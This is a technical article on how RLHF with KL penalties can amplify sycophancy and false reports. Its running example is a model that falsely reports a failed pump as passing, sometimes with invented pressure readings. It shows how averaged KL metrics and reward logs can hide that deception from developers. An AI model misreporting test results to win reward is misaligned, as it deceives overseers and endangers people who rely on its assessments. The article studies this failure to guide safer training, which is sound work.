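Shapira and colleagues then looked for reward gaps in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, a collection of factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA with users' mistaken beliefs added. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat and adding that the answer is probably yes. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

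The model generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. The responses instructed to support the user's view had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across benchmarks and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

So correction scored at least as well on most prompts, and on those the weak-pressure condition predicts that training reduces sycophancy. The estimate for the remaining prompts is also uncertain. Responses written under the instruction to agree may sound more encouraging or assured, and a reward model may score them higher for that tone rather than for the agreement. The comparison did not control for length or sentiment. Also, not every suggested belief was false. For example, one prompt suggests blue as the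 answer to a question about the model's favourite colour.

They next tested whether the gap predicts how selecting responses by reward changes the share of sycophantic answers. They drew N responses per prompt from a different model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts with a gap towards agreement and fell on the others. The rise would be expected, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, but the test does show that a gap measured on responses written to instructions carries over to responses another model writes without those instructions.

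They also compared the Llama model with a version trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, but one comparison isn't enough to separate the effect of the reward gap from the effects of everything else that changed in training.

### A minimal correction to the reward

If a developer can detect the unwanted behaviour, the reward can include a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues asked for the smallest change that stops amplification. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference model does, they looked for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tilted optimum. They proved that this policy is unique, and that ordinary training reaches it if the reward of every agreeing response is lower by

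$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

For the simple pump case, the formula gives λ = 1 at every β. This penalty cancels the reward gap, so the rate of false passes stays at 0.1%. With the invented pressure readings, the penalty needed depends on β. It is 0 at β = 0.5, where training already makes the policy more honest, but 1.08 at β = 0.2 and 1.54 at β = 0.1. A penalty that is large enough at one setting can therefore be too small after developers weaken the KL term.

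The correction limits how often the policy reports a false pass, but it penalizes all false passes equally, so their relative odds don't change. At β = 0.2, the corrected policy misreports the test in only 0.1% of outputs, but nearly all of those contain the invented readings, compared with 1% of the reference model's false passes. Judges would see no more false passes than before, but would find them harder to doubt.

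Computing a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents sycophancy from rising on average. They did not train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

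The penalty also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. Developers can apply it to factual questions with known answers. For the pump, they would need the test record, which the judge lacks, though they could train on old repairs whose records they have. If they use a detector that makes mistakes, training can also exploit those mistakes, just as it exploits the judge's.

### Rewards without a practical upper limit

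The pump example needs a reward gap of only 1. Kwa and colleagues studied a more extreme and dangerous case, in which errors in the reward have no upper limit. They call it *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their theorem applies when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Under these conditions, for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model within the limit.

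The construction raises the probability that the reward exceeds a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative odds on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average reward rises by at least about c, since probability c/t moves to rewards above t. The KL divergence is at most roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks towards zero as t rises.

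Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, and the policy is reweighted so that its reward exceeds a chosen threshold with probability c divided by that threshold, where c is 10. With a threshold of 10,000, the policy exceeds it once in 1,000 outputs, its average reward rises by 15, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the policy exceeds it only once in 100,000 outputs. The average reward still rises by 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. A larger c would increase the average reward further.

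This reward need not reflect any usefulness. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true usefulness plus an error. They show that if usefulness is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference model's when the KL divergence is small, and converges to it as the divergence approaches zero. The heavy-tailed error can supply all the extra reward. The formula for the tilted optimum also fails here, because Z is infinite at every β and no policy is best.

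For language models, the theorem assumes that adding a token to a text has no random consequences and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold in ordinary RLHF, such as when a chatbot writes one answer, but the theorem doesn't cover agents whose actions have random effects.

The problem can also arise without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, assuming that errors in the reward are independent of usefulness. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than usefulness, average usefulness eventually returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises, because a very high score most likely comes from a single extreme error. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, usefulness keeps growing, but this result can fail without independence. For example, if light-tailed errors average zero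 at every level of quality but occur only among mediocre outputs, a high threshold mostly selects mediocre outputs whose errors raised their scores.

### What tests of reward models found

A reward model that reads texts of limited length has a highest possible score, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts Llama 7B-chat wrote. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

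Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the study also used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was of little use to a policy under a KL penalty. A policy that copied Llama 99% of the time and wrote this sequence the other 1% would raise its average reward by about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could always answer from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own outputs.

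Producing the sequence required such a large KL divergence because Llama would almost never write it. Its log probability was about −1,340, while that of the false pass is −6.9. A KL penalty is a good defence against strange strings that happen to score well, but a poor one against fluent false sentences that the reference model already writes now and then.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails on purpose. They kept the sign of each score and raised its magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which stretches the extremes without changing which of two outputs scores higher. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty at β = 1 and scored the results with a stronger reward model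 that was not used in training.

With the stretched rewards, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Stretching the rewards did not change the ranking of outputs, so the size of the rewards alone caused the difference. The collapse came as the divergence grew, so it resembles ordinary over-optimization more than the behavior of the theorem's policies, which barely diverge from the reference. Runs with a different penalty, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, did not collapse.

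### Would developers notice?

One reply to the theorem is that extreme rewards are easy to catch. Training normally has to sample an output before it can reinforce it, and a reward of 10,000 stands out in a log where most rewards are near 1. This reply is strong for current training methods. It would be weaker if a model had learned to pursue reward in general and found an extreme output only after training, or if future methods left fewer samples for people to inspect.

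The reply gives no protection in the pump case. A false pass earns a reward of 1, and a real pass might earn the same, so nothing in the reward log distinguishes them. Developers would have to compare the assessment with the test record to tell them apart.

Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and that the theorem's policies are only one of many high-scoring families. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which might let usefulness grow too. They are less hopeful about a fixed KL budget, because they argue that once rewards are large, a policy gains more by giving up quality to exploit bigger errors than by making its exploits rarer. Bounding the reward also has drawbacks. A trading system that earned the same reward for a large profit as for an enormous one would have no incentive to pursue the enormous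 one.

Light tails don't guarantee good results either. Gao and others saw true quality fall even though open reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happened because errors depend on quality, so that outputs with large errors tend to be bad. The pump case has this dependence, and the false report comes to dominate even though the reward can only be 0 or 1.

### When amplification fails

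If the judge scores the truth higher, the same reweighting suppresses the falsehood. With a reward gap of −1 instead of 1, the policy misreports the test about once in 150,000 outputs at β = 0.2 and once in 22 million at β = 0.1. Either a judge who reads the test record or a program that checks the reported pressure against it would produce this result. If the falsehood and the truth receive equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy.

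In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system that can read the record argues against the first before a judge who can't. Shapira and colleagues mention debate as an alternative to relying on human ratings but did not study it. In the odds formula, a rebuttal helps by lowering the average reward of the false claim. If the opponent exposes 90% of false reports of a pass, and exposed reports earn 0, the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy then misreports the test 0.27% of the time instead of 96%.

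The falsehood still becomes more common than under the reference, because being caught carries no penalty. If an exposed false pass earns −1, the average gap turns negative once the opponent exposes more than half of the false passes. But if the opponent also makes misleading attacks that lower the reward for honest reports, the gap shifts back in the falsehood's favor.

Amplification also fails if the reference model gives the false claim zero probability, but language models rarely do this for a fluent sentence. Extreme rarity gives limited protection. At β = 0.04, a falsehood with a reference probability of one in a billion is still the policy's most likely report if training reaches the optimum.

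## What it costs to change one crucial claim

For a given reward and KL coefficient β, we can use the tilted optimum to calculate how often the best policy misreports the pump's test. Conversely, we can calculate the minimum KL divergence required for a given increase in false reports, whatever the reward or training method.

Let an *event* be any set of outputs, such as all the assessments that falsely report a pass, however they word it. If the reference model produces the event with probability p and the policy produces it with probability q, the total KL is at least

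$$d(q \,\|\, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This is the KL divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes each, "the event happens" and "it doesn't".

### Merging outcomes cannot increase the divergence

The graduate textbook *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) derives the bound from the data-processing inequality. Under this inequality, two distributions never become easier to tell apart when samples from both go through the same process. Sorting thousands of different assessments into "false pass" and "anything else" is such a process, and the divergence between the two distributions over these groups is d(q‖p).

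The proof for two groups is short. Write π_E for the policy's distribution over outputs within the event, and π_ref,E for the reference model's. An output y in the event has probability qπ_E(y) under the policy and pπ_ref,E(y) under the reference, so the outputs in the event contribute

$$\sum_{y \in E} \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + q\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref},E}).$$

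The remaining outputs, which form the set N, contribute a matching expression with 1 − q and 1 − p. Adding the two gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = d(q \,\|\, p) + q\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref},E}) + (1-q)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref},N}).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least d(q‖p).

The last equation also shows where a given divergence comes from. In the earlier example with three kinds of assessment, the optimum at β = 0.2 had a total KL of 0.80 nats and made false passes 44 times as common, raising them from 0.1% to 4.4%. That increase accounts for only 0.12 nats. The other 0.68 come from an improvement, the shift among honest reports towards those with a repair plan.

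### The cheapest policy changes only how often the event occurs

The total KL equals d(q‖p) when the policy and the reference model have the same conditional distributions within the event and outside it. For a given q, the policy with the lowest KL therefore multiplies the reference model's probability of every false pass by q/p and of every other assessment by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

To build such a policy for q = 50%, we can toss a fair coin before each assessment. On heads, we sample from the reference model until it writes a false pass, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. On tails, we sample until it writes anything else. The false passes would have the same distribution of style, length and invented details as the reference model's own, so someone who saw only false passes could not tell whether this policy or the reference model produced them.

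For q = 100%, the coin always lands heads and the KL is ln(1/p). When the judge gives only two rewards, one for false passes and one for everything else, the tilted optimum is also a coin-toss policy, so no policy with the same rate of false passes has a lower KL.

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Suppose the honest and false assessments differ in one word, "failed" or "passed", and the earlier text doesn't indicate which will follow. The policy that makes the false assessment more likely with the least divergence changes the probabilities only at that word, so the total divergence equals the divergence there.

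If the earlier text does give a hint, the KL divergence is spread over the hint and the claim. Suppose the reference model omits the test conditions in 1% of its assessments. One in ten of those assessments reports a false pass, and assessments that state the conditions never do. Among policies with 50% false passes, the one with the lowest KL divergence omits the conditions about half the time, which contributes 1.635 nats. When it omits them, it nearly always reports a pass, which adds 1.126 nats averaged over all assessments. The total is 2.76 nats, the same as when the whole change falls on a single word.

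Training may not find the policy with the lowest KL divergence for a given rate of falsehoods. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train copies of language models to produce chosen rare outputs more often, to help estimate how often the original models produce them. They want each copy to raise the probability of all such outputs by similar factors, as the lowest-KL policy would, but warn that training can instead concentrate probability on the few that are easiest to find. Concentrating probability this way increases the KL divergence for the same rate of falsehoods. The formula therefore gives the highest rate that a total KL permits, and actual training may end up well below it.

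### The cost grows with the logarithm of rarity

For the pump, p = 0.001, and the formula gives these minimum costs.

| Rate of false passes | Increase over the reference | Least total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 times | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 10 times | 0.014 |
| 13% | 130 times | 0.51 |
| 50% | 500 times | 2.76 |
| 90% | 900 times | 5.89 |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 6.91 |

Doubling the rate of false passes requires less than a thousandth of a nat, and half a nat is enough to make one assessment in eight false. Even always reporting a pass can be worthwhile under a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the 6.91 nats this requires subtract 0.69 from the objective, but the average reward rises by 0.999.

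To see why these numbers are so small, expand the logarithms:

$$d(q \,\|\, p) = q\ln\frac{1}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-p} - h(q),$$

where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of a two-outcome choice, which is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. When the event is rare, the middle term is close to zero. The cost is then roughly q ln(1/p), less a discount of up to 0.69 nats. At q = 50%, that is 3.45 − 0.69, or 2.76.

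Like the break-even β, the KL needed to make a falsehood certain depends on the falsehood's rarity only through a logarithm. If the reference model produces the falsehood once in a million outputs, making it certain takes 13.8 nats, only twice as much as if it produced it once in 1,000. Similarly, singling out one item among a million takes about twenty yes-or-no questions, compared with about ten for one among 1,000.

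Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, turn the same expansion into a quick upper limit on the new probability:

$$q \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

At 2.76 nats and p = 0.001, this gives 50%, which is almost exact because the entropy is largest at q = 1/2. For small divergences, it gives a value that is much too high.

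*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support decisions, uses d(1/2‖p₀) as the least KL budget that could reverse a system's usual choice between two options, where p₀ is the probability of the usual choice. If the usual choice is correct, moving from 99% to 99.9% reliability makes the wrong choice ten times rarer but raises the required budget by only 1.15 nats, from 1.61 to 2.76. Moving to 99.99% adds another 1.15 nats. The paper describes the budget as accelerating sharply as p₀ approaches 1, which may make a highly reliable system sound better protected than it is. The curve looks steep because each tenfold reduction in errors covers a smaller range of p₀.

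Lambert calls the penalty large for outputs that the reference model rarely writes, but it is large only on this logarithmic scale. Each false pass is 500 times as likely under the 50% policy as under the reference model, yet its log ratio is only 6.2. Half the policy's outputs have that log ratio, and the other half have a log ratio of −0.69.

### A spelling and a safety verdict cost the same

Suppose the reference model spells "gauge" as "gage" in one assessment in 1,000. One policy uses that spelling half the time and otherwise writes as the reference would. Another policy spells normally but reports a false pass half the time. The calculation is the same for both:

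$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} = 3.107 - 0.346 = 2.76 \text{ nats}.$$

If a plant has 200 failed pumps assessed each year, the spelling policy puts an uncommon variant in about 100 assessments, which hardly matters. The misreporting policy gets about 100 unsafe repairs approved a year, compared with one every five years under the reference model. The KL divergence is the same in both cases, and it doesn't depend on whether the pumps supply cooling water to a reactor or fill a garden pond.

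The formula for KL divergence contains only probabilities, so what a text means doesn't affect the result. Polyanskiy and Wu note that a one-to-one transformation of the outputs leaves the divergence unchanged, so we could replace every text with a unique serial number and get the same value. If the reference model produces the spelling change and the false pass equally often, any KL budget that permits the first therefore also permits the second.

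Beneficial changes require the same minimum KL divergence as harmful ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, applies the bound to the event that a solution is correct. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that solves it half the time must also diverge from the reference by at least 2.76 nats. If developers make the budget too small for such a change, they will prevent training from making rare correct solutions common, as well as rare falsehoods.

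### The probability that matters is that of the whole persuasive package

The p in the formula should be the probability that the output contains everything the judge must see to approve the repair and nothing that would prevent approval. A false sentence about the test isn't enough if a later paragraph contradicts it.

Suppose the reference model falsely writes in 1% of assessments that the pump passed, but corrects the mistake before the end in 90% of those. It then deceives the judge in only 0.1% of assessments. A policy that raises the probability of the false sentence to 50%, and continues each assessment as the reference would, has a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the reference. It still retracts 90% of its false sentences, so it deceives the judge only 5% of the time. A policy can deceive the judge that often with a KL divergence of just 0.15 nats by making the false assessments that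 contain no later correction more likely. Deceiving the judge half the time requires at least 2.76 nats, not the 1.61 nats calculated from the probability of the false sentence alone.

A more demanding judge makes the package rarer. If the judge approves only when the assessment includes plausible pressure readings, and one uncorrected false pass in 1,000 has them, then p falls to one in a million. A 50% rate now requires 6.21 nats instead of 2.76. This improves protection, but only modestly for a requirement that excludes 99.9% of the false passes.

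p should also cover every wording of the false pass, because deceiving the judge doesn't require any particular text. An enormous number of differently worded assessments report a false pass, and together they have a probability of 0.001. Making the policy always write some assessment in this group takes 6.91 nats. Using the probability of one exact text would make p far too small. If each of an assessment's 1,000 tokens has probability 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and making the policy write exactly that text every time would take 693 nats.

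### Independent false claims add up

Some deceptions need several false claims at once. Suppose the judge approves a repair only if five separate tests succeed, all five have failed, and the reference model misreports each one once in 1,000 outputs, independently of the others. The chance that it misreports all five is 10⁻¹⁵. A policy that misreports all five every time uses ln(10¹⁵), or 34.5 nats, of the KL budget, five times as much as for one test. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that, in general, the divergences of independent parts add up.

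A policy that deceives only part of the time needs extra KL to make its false reports coincide. If it misreports each of the five tests half the time, independently, its total KL is 5 × 2.76, or 13.8 nats. But all five reports are false together in only one output in 32, so the judge usually sees at least one failure. Getting all five wrong in the same half of the outputs takes 16.6 nats, 2.8 more, because the errors almost never coincide under the reference model. With a budget of 6.91 nats, enough to make one false claim certain, the policy could misreport all five tests together in only about one output in five.

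This protection depends on the errors being independent, but errors in one document often have a common source. The reference model may occasionally confuse the failed pump with another that passed every test, and then report five false results that agree with one another. If this happens once in 2,000 outputs, p is 0.0005 rather than 10⁻¹⁵. A policy could then misreport all five tests half the time with a KL divergence of 3.1 nats, barely more than it would need to misreport a single test. A long, consistent false story requires a large KL divergence only if the reference model rarely produces the whole story.

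### What a small total KL guarantees

If we know the total KL for a prompt, the formula for d(q‖p) also guarantees an upper limit on the rate of any event, whatever the judge rewards. At 0.02 nats, an event with p = 0.001 can rise to a rate of at most about 1.2%, so a policy that close to the reference model must report the pump's test correctly in nearly 99% of outputs.

Using the formula requires knowing p. Pinsker's inequality, which we met earlier, needs only the total KL:

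$$|q - p| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Polyanskiy and Wu prove it by merging outcomes, as before, and then writing the two-outcome divergence as an integral:

$$d(q \,\|\, p) = \int_p^q \frac{q-t}{t(1-t)}\, dt \;\ge\; 4\int_p^q (q-t)\, dt = 2(q-p)^2.$$

The inequality holds because t(1 − t) is at most 1/4. Since the total KL is at least d(q‖p), it is also at least 2(q − p)², and rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

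The proof shows why the result is loose for rare events. Near t = 0.001, the factor 1/(t(1 − t)) is about 1,000, and the proof replaces it with 4. Ordentlich and Weinberger found a sharper version, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues use to show that

$$q \le p + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\max\{\ln(1/p),\, 2\}}}.$$

The table compares the resulting limits on the rate of false passes when p = 0.001.

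| Total KL (nats) | Exact maximum | Pinsker | Sharper Pinsker | Quick limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2% | 10.1% | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 22.5% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 22% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 2.76 | 50% | no limit | 63% | 50% |

Pinsker's inequality is still useful when nobody knows p, or when there are too many possible falsehoods to list. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses it to bound how much fine-tuning can change a model's rate of harmful outputs, without specifying how the reference model's harmful outputs are distributed. The bound applies to the average rate over prompts, so the rate on a particular prompt can change by more.

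A very small total KL limits a falsehood's absolute rate much better than its relative increase. At 0.02 nats, the rise from 0.1% to 1.2% is twelvefold, and an event that the reference model produces once in a billion outputs could reach about 0.15%, which is 1.5 million times as often. A 0.15% risk may be acceptable for one assessment, but it is a more serious problem for a widely used model. Yang and colleagues point out that with more than a billion users, even one-in-a-billion failures can occur many times. Keeping rare events rare at that scale requires a limit on the probability ratio itself, or a penalty that rises faster than the ratio's logarithm.

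## How averaging over tokens and prompts hides a large change

Making the pump's false pass certain takes a total of 6.91 nats for one output on one prompt. Developers often check the average divergence over the tokens of an output or the prompts in a training set. That average can look negligible even if the policy misreports every failed test. Averaging can also weaken the penalty, but only if developers average the divergence and not the reward.

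### Total KL is a sum over tokens

Because an output's probability is a product over its tokens, its log ratio between policy and reference is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Averaging that sum over the policy's outputs gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence, in the form that Tang and Munos (2025) give in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

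Each term in the KL sum compares the two models' next-token probabilities after the same preceding text, $y_{<t}$. The policy generates this text, so a change that follows a passage the policy rarely generates adds little to the total.

In the one-word version of the pump example, only the word "failed" or "passed" differs, and nothing earlier hints at the choice. If a policy always writes "passed", all 6.91 nats of KL come from that word. Averaged over the assessment's 1,000 tokens, the KL is 0.0069 nats per token, or 0.00069 in an assessment of 10,000 tokens. A policy could reach the same 0.0069 without making any false claims, by turning every even choice between two words into a 56–44 choice.

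A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough for a model to always produce an output that the reference model produces about once in 22,000 attempts.

| Tokens in the output | Per-token KL of a certain false pass | Total KL allowed at 0.01 nats per token | Rarest output this can make certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.069 | 1 | 1 in 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
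| 10,000 | 0.00069 | 100 | 1 in 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Unlike a budget on total KL, a per-token budget therefore allows more total KL as outputs get longer, even if the judge's decision still depends on one word.

### Summed and averaged penalties

If a penalty adds up the divergence over all tokens, a longer text does not reduce it. At β = 0.1, the penalty for giving a false pass with certainty is 0.69 whether the assessment has 100 tokens or 10,000, because tokens whose probabilities are unchanged add zero.

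Now suppose developers divide the divergence by the number of tokens T and subtract the result from an undivided reward. For outputs of equal length, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{\beta}{T}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

so the effective coefficient on the total KL is β/T, and the tilted optimum multiplies the odds of a false pass by exp(TΔ/β) instead of exp(Δ/β). With a reward gap of 1 and a reference probability of 0.001 at every length, a coefficient of β = 10 gives these rates of false passes.

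| Tokens | Effective coefficient if averaged | False passes, summed penalty | False passes, averaged penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.11% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.11% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11% | practically 100% |

With the averaged penalty, the false pass becomes as likely as the truth at a length of about 69 tokens. Developers who tuned β on short answers and then trained on long reports would weaken the penalty without changing any setting. For the 1,000-token assessment, β would have to exceed 145 to keep the false pass below 50%.

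Developers have a reason to average the divergence over tokens. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on answering questions across languages from English sources, uses a divergence penalty to hold a model close to a teacher model. It notes that a summed penalty is β times the length times the average divergence, which can push the model towards shorter outputs. Averaging removes the dependence on length and makes β easier to tune across datasets. This is sensible if the policy diverges a little at every token, as it would after a change of style. But the divergence from one false claim doesn't grow with the length of the text around it, so dividing by the length shrinks the penalty for that claim.

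Dividing each output's KL term by its length also weakens the penalty on long outputs relative to short ones. A policy can then reduce the penalty for a false pass by putting it in a longer assessment, provided the reference model writes long assessments often enough.

### What current implementations do

Shah and colleagues describe PPO-style RLHF as adding the KL penalty to the task reward. The return for a whole output is then its score minus β times the sum, rather than the average, of its per-token log ratios, so the effective coefficient remains β.

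Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt. It computes each output's *advantage*, A, by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the standard objective, which takes A minus β times an estimate of the KL for each token, then averages over the output's L tokens.

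The KL term is therefore a per-token average, which looks like the β/T case. But training follows the gradient, and the reward part of the gradient has the same divisor. For freshly sampled outputs, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{L}\left[A \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla \widehat{D}_t\right],$$

where D̂ₜ is the estimated KL at token t. The first sum is the gradient of the whole output's log probability, just as in an undivided objective. Dividing the bracket by L makes the update smaller for long outputs but doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty, so the effective coefficient stays at β.

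The same holds for later variants, which mostly change the divisor but still apply it to everything in the loss. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the batch and Dr. GRPO by a constant, to stop the loss from treating long and short responses differently. *Loss Types*, the documentation for the Swift training library, also gives total tokens as the divisor for DAPO.

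| Method | Divisor for the KL term | Same divisor for the reward term? | Effective coefficient on total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL in the reward | none | yes | β |
| Original GRPO | length of the output | yes | β |
| DAPO-style loss with a KL term | tokens in the batch | yes | β |
| Dr. GRPO-style loss with a KL term | a constant | yes | β |
| Average KL subtracted from an undivided reward | length of the output | no | β/T |

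Many of these recipes use a very small KL coefficient or none. Hugging Face's trainer sets the coefficient, β, to 0 by default, and a recipe in its *TRL documentation* uses 0.001 to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. The verl library leaves its KL loss off by default, but its *Config Explanation* recommends turning it on for GRPO, with a coefficient of 0.001.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can weaken GRPO's KL penalty even when dividing by length does not. If one output in a group of 16 is a false pass with reward 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is about 0.25. Dividing by it widens the reward gap in that group from 1 to about 4, which has about the same effect as cutting β to a quarter of its value.

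### GRPO's penalty can reverse the order of the divergence

GRPO usually estimates each token's KL as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. On average this equals the intended divergence. Tang and Munos show that its gradient is a different matter. Differentiating the estimate inside the loss gives, on average, the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite order, reference relative to policy. With a penalty in that order, the best policy is no longer the tilted optimum but

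$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{rev}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In small simulations, Tang and Munos found that training converged to this policy rather than the intended one.

The difference matters for rare falsehoods. If the only choice is between "failed" and "passed", the formula applies directly to that choice, with p = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1.

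| β | False passes under the intended penalty | False passes under the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |

The reversed divergence weights each word by how often the reference model writes it, so "passed" has almost no weight and the penalty mainly discourages making "failed" rare. Raising false passes to 50% gives a divergence of 0.69 nats in this order, compared with 2.76 in the intended one. At moderate β, the reversed penalty protects against false passes much less well than the intended one. It protects better when β is very small, because it keeps the probability of "failed" from reaching zero.

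These percentages are not forecasts, because real GRPO runs also rescale rewards, limit the size of updates and stop before they converge. Shah and colleagues found that training on mathematics was stable with this estimate in the loss, although a version with the correct gradient performed better. Developers therefore can't infer from stable training which divergence they are penalizing.

### Averaging over prompts

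The training objective averages over prompts as well. Suppose 1% of the prompts ask for an assessment of a failed pump. If the policy always reports a false pass on those and otherwise matches the reference model, the average total KL is 0.01 × 6.91, or 0.069 nats. Also averaging over 1,000 tokens gives 0.000069 nats per token.

With a KL penalty, the rarity of failed pumps doesn't change how often the tilted optimum misreports them, because the objective averages the reward and the penalty over the same prompts. At β = 0.1, it misreports 96% of failed pumps whether they make up 1% of the prompts or all of them. The deception is harder to see in the average when those prompts are rare.

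A budget on the average lets a policy diverge more on some prompts if it diverges less on others. A limit of 0.02 nats on each prompt keeps the rate of false passes to at most about 1.2%. If the limit applies only to the average, the policy can diverge by 2 nats on each failed pump and not at all elsewhere, which permits a false pass on 39% of the failed pumps.

Developers can undo this dilution by computing total KL separately for each kind of prompt, or by looking at the highest values instead of the mean. The prompts about failed pumps would then stand out, with 6.91 nats each. Prompts on which training had made a rare correct answer common would also stand out, so someone would still have to read the outputs to tell the two apart.

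### Would one altered word stand out?

Developers can also look at individual tokens, which can reveal a change that an average hides. If a policy always writes "passed" where the reference would write it once in 1,000 times, the log ratio is 6.91 at that word and zero everywhere else. A plot of log ratios would show a single spike on the most important word in the assessment, as it would in the simplest version of the pump example.

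The spike can disappear if earlier words make the false claim more likely. To find out how the best policy treats those words, we can write the tilted optimum one token at a time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) sets up the problem this way, with an unfinished text as the state and the next token as the action. For an unfinished text s, let Z(s) be the reference model's average of exp(r/β) over all the ways it might finish s. Adding up the tilted optimum over every output that begins with s gives

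$$\pi^*(s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\, \frac{Z(s)}{Z}.$$

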